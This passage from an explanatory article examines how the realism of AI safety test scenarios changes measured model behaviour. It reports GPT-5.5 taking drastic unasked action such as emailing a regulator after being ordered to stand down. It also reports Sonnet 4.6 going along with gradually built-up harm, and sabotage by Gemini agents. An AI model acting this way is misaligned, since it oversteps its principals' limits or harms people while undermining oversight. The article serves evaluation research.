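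The last column of the table shows that an unrealistic test can err in either direction. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps unasked, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and couldn't reach a human. The realistic versions never combined these conditions, and in them GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the normal channels. Having nobody to turn to was probably an essential premise, as it is for the woman in the locked room.

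Sonnet 4.6 looked safer in the original tests than in the realistic ones. In the original scenarios, the harm tended to be explicit, and the model refused. When the harm was part of routine work for a plausible employer, or built up gradually, the model often went along with it, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning.

Realism by itself therefore doesn't make models look better or worse, though one set of results might suggest that it does. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that researchers testing Google's Gemini agents with a system called Gram reduced measured sabotage almost to zero by making the settings more realistic and giving fewer nudges to misbehave. This supports the complaint about contrived scenarios, but because the researchers changed both things, the overall result doesn't show whether the models had been responding to the nudges or to the artificial setting.

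Scenarios that more closely resemble everyday work are also more likely to drift from what the tester wanted to examine. A measure of how well the tests of GPT-5.5 kept to their purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. All these scores come from AI judges, and Ahlqvist and colleagues hadn't checked most of them against human judgement.

They also spent a similar amount of computing power on much longer tests with many attempts. This uncovered more worrying behaviour than the realistic tests did, but in scenarios that the models found less believable. The longer tests are probably the better choice for finding out whether a behaviour is possible, while predicting what a model will usually do requires the realistic tests and some idea of how often the situation arises.

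Other researchers avoid much of the invention by replaying real conversations up to a certain point and letting a new model continue them. In OpenAI's version, according to Ahlqvist and colleagues, models suspect a test about as often as they do in real use. If the conversations are a fair sample, this method can also estimate how often common behaviours will occur. It is less useful for studying a dangerous opportunity that no model has yet had, because testers have no real conversation to replay and must still invent one.
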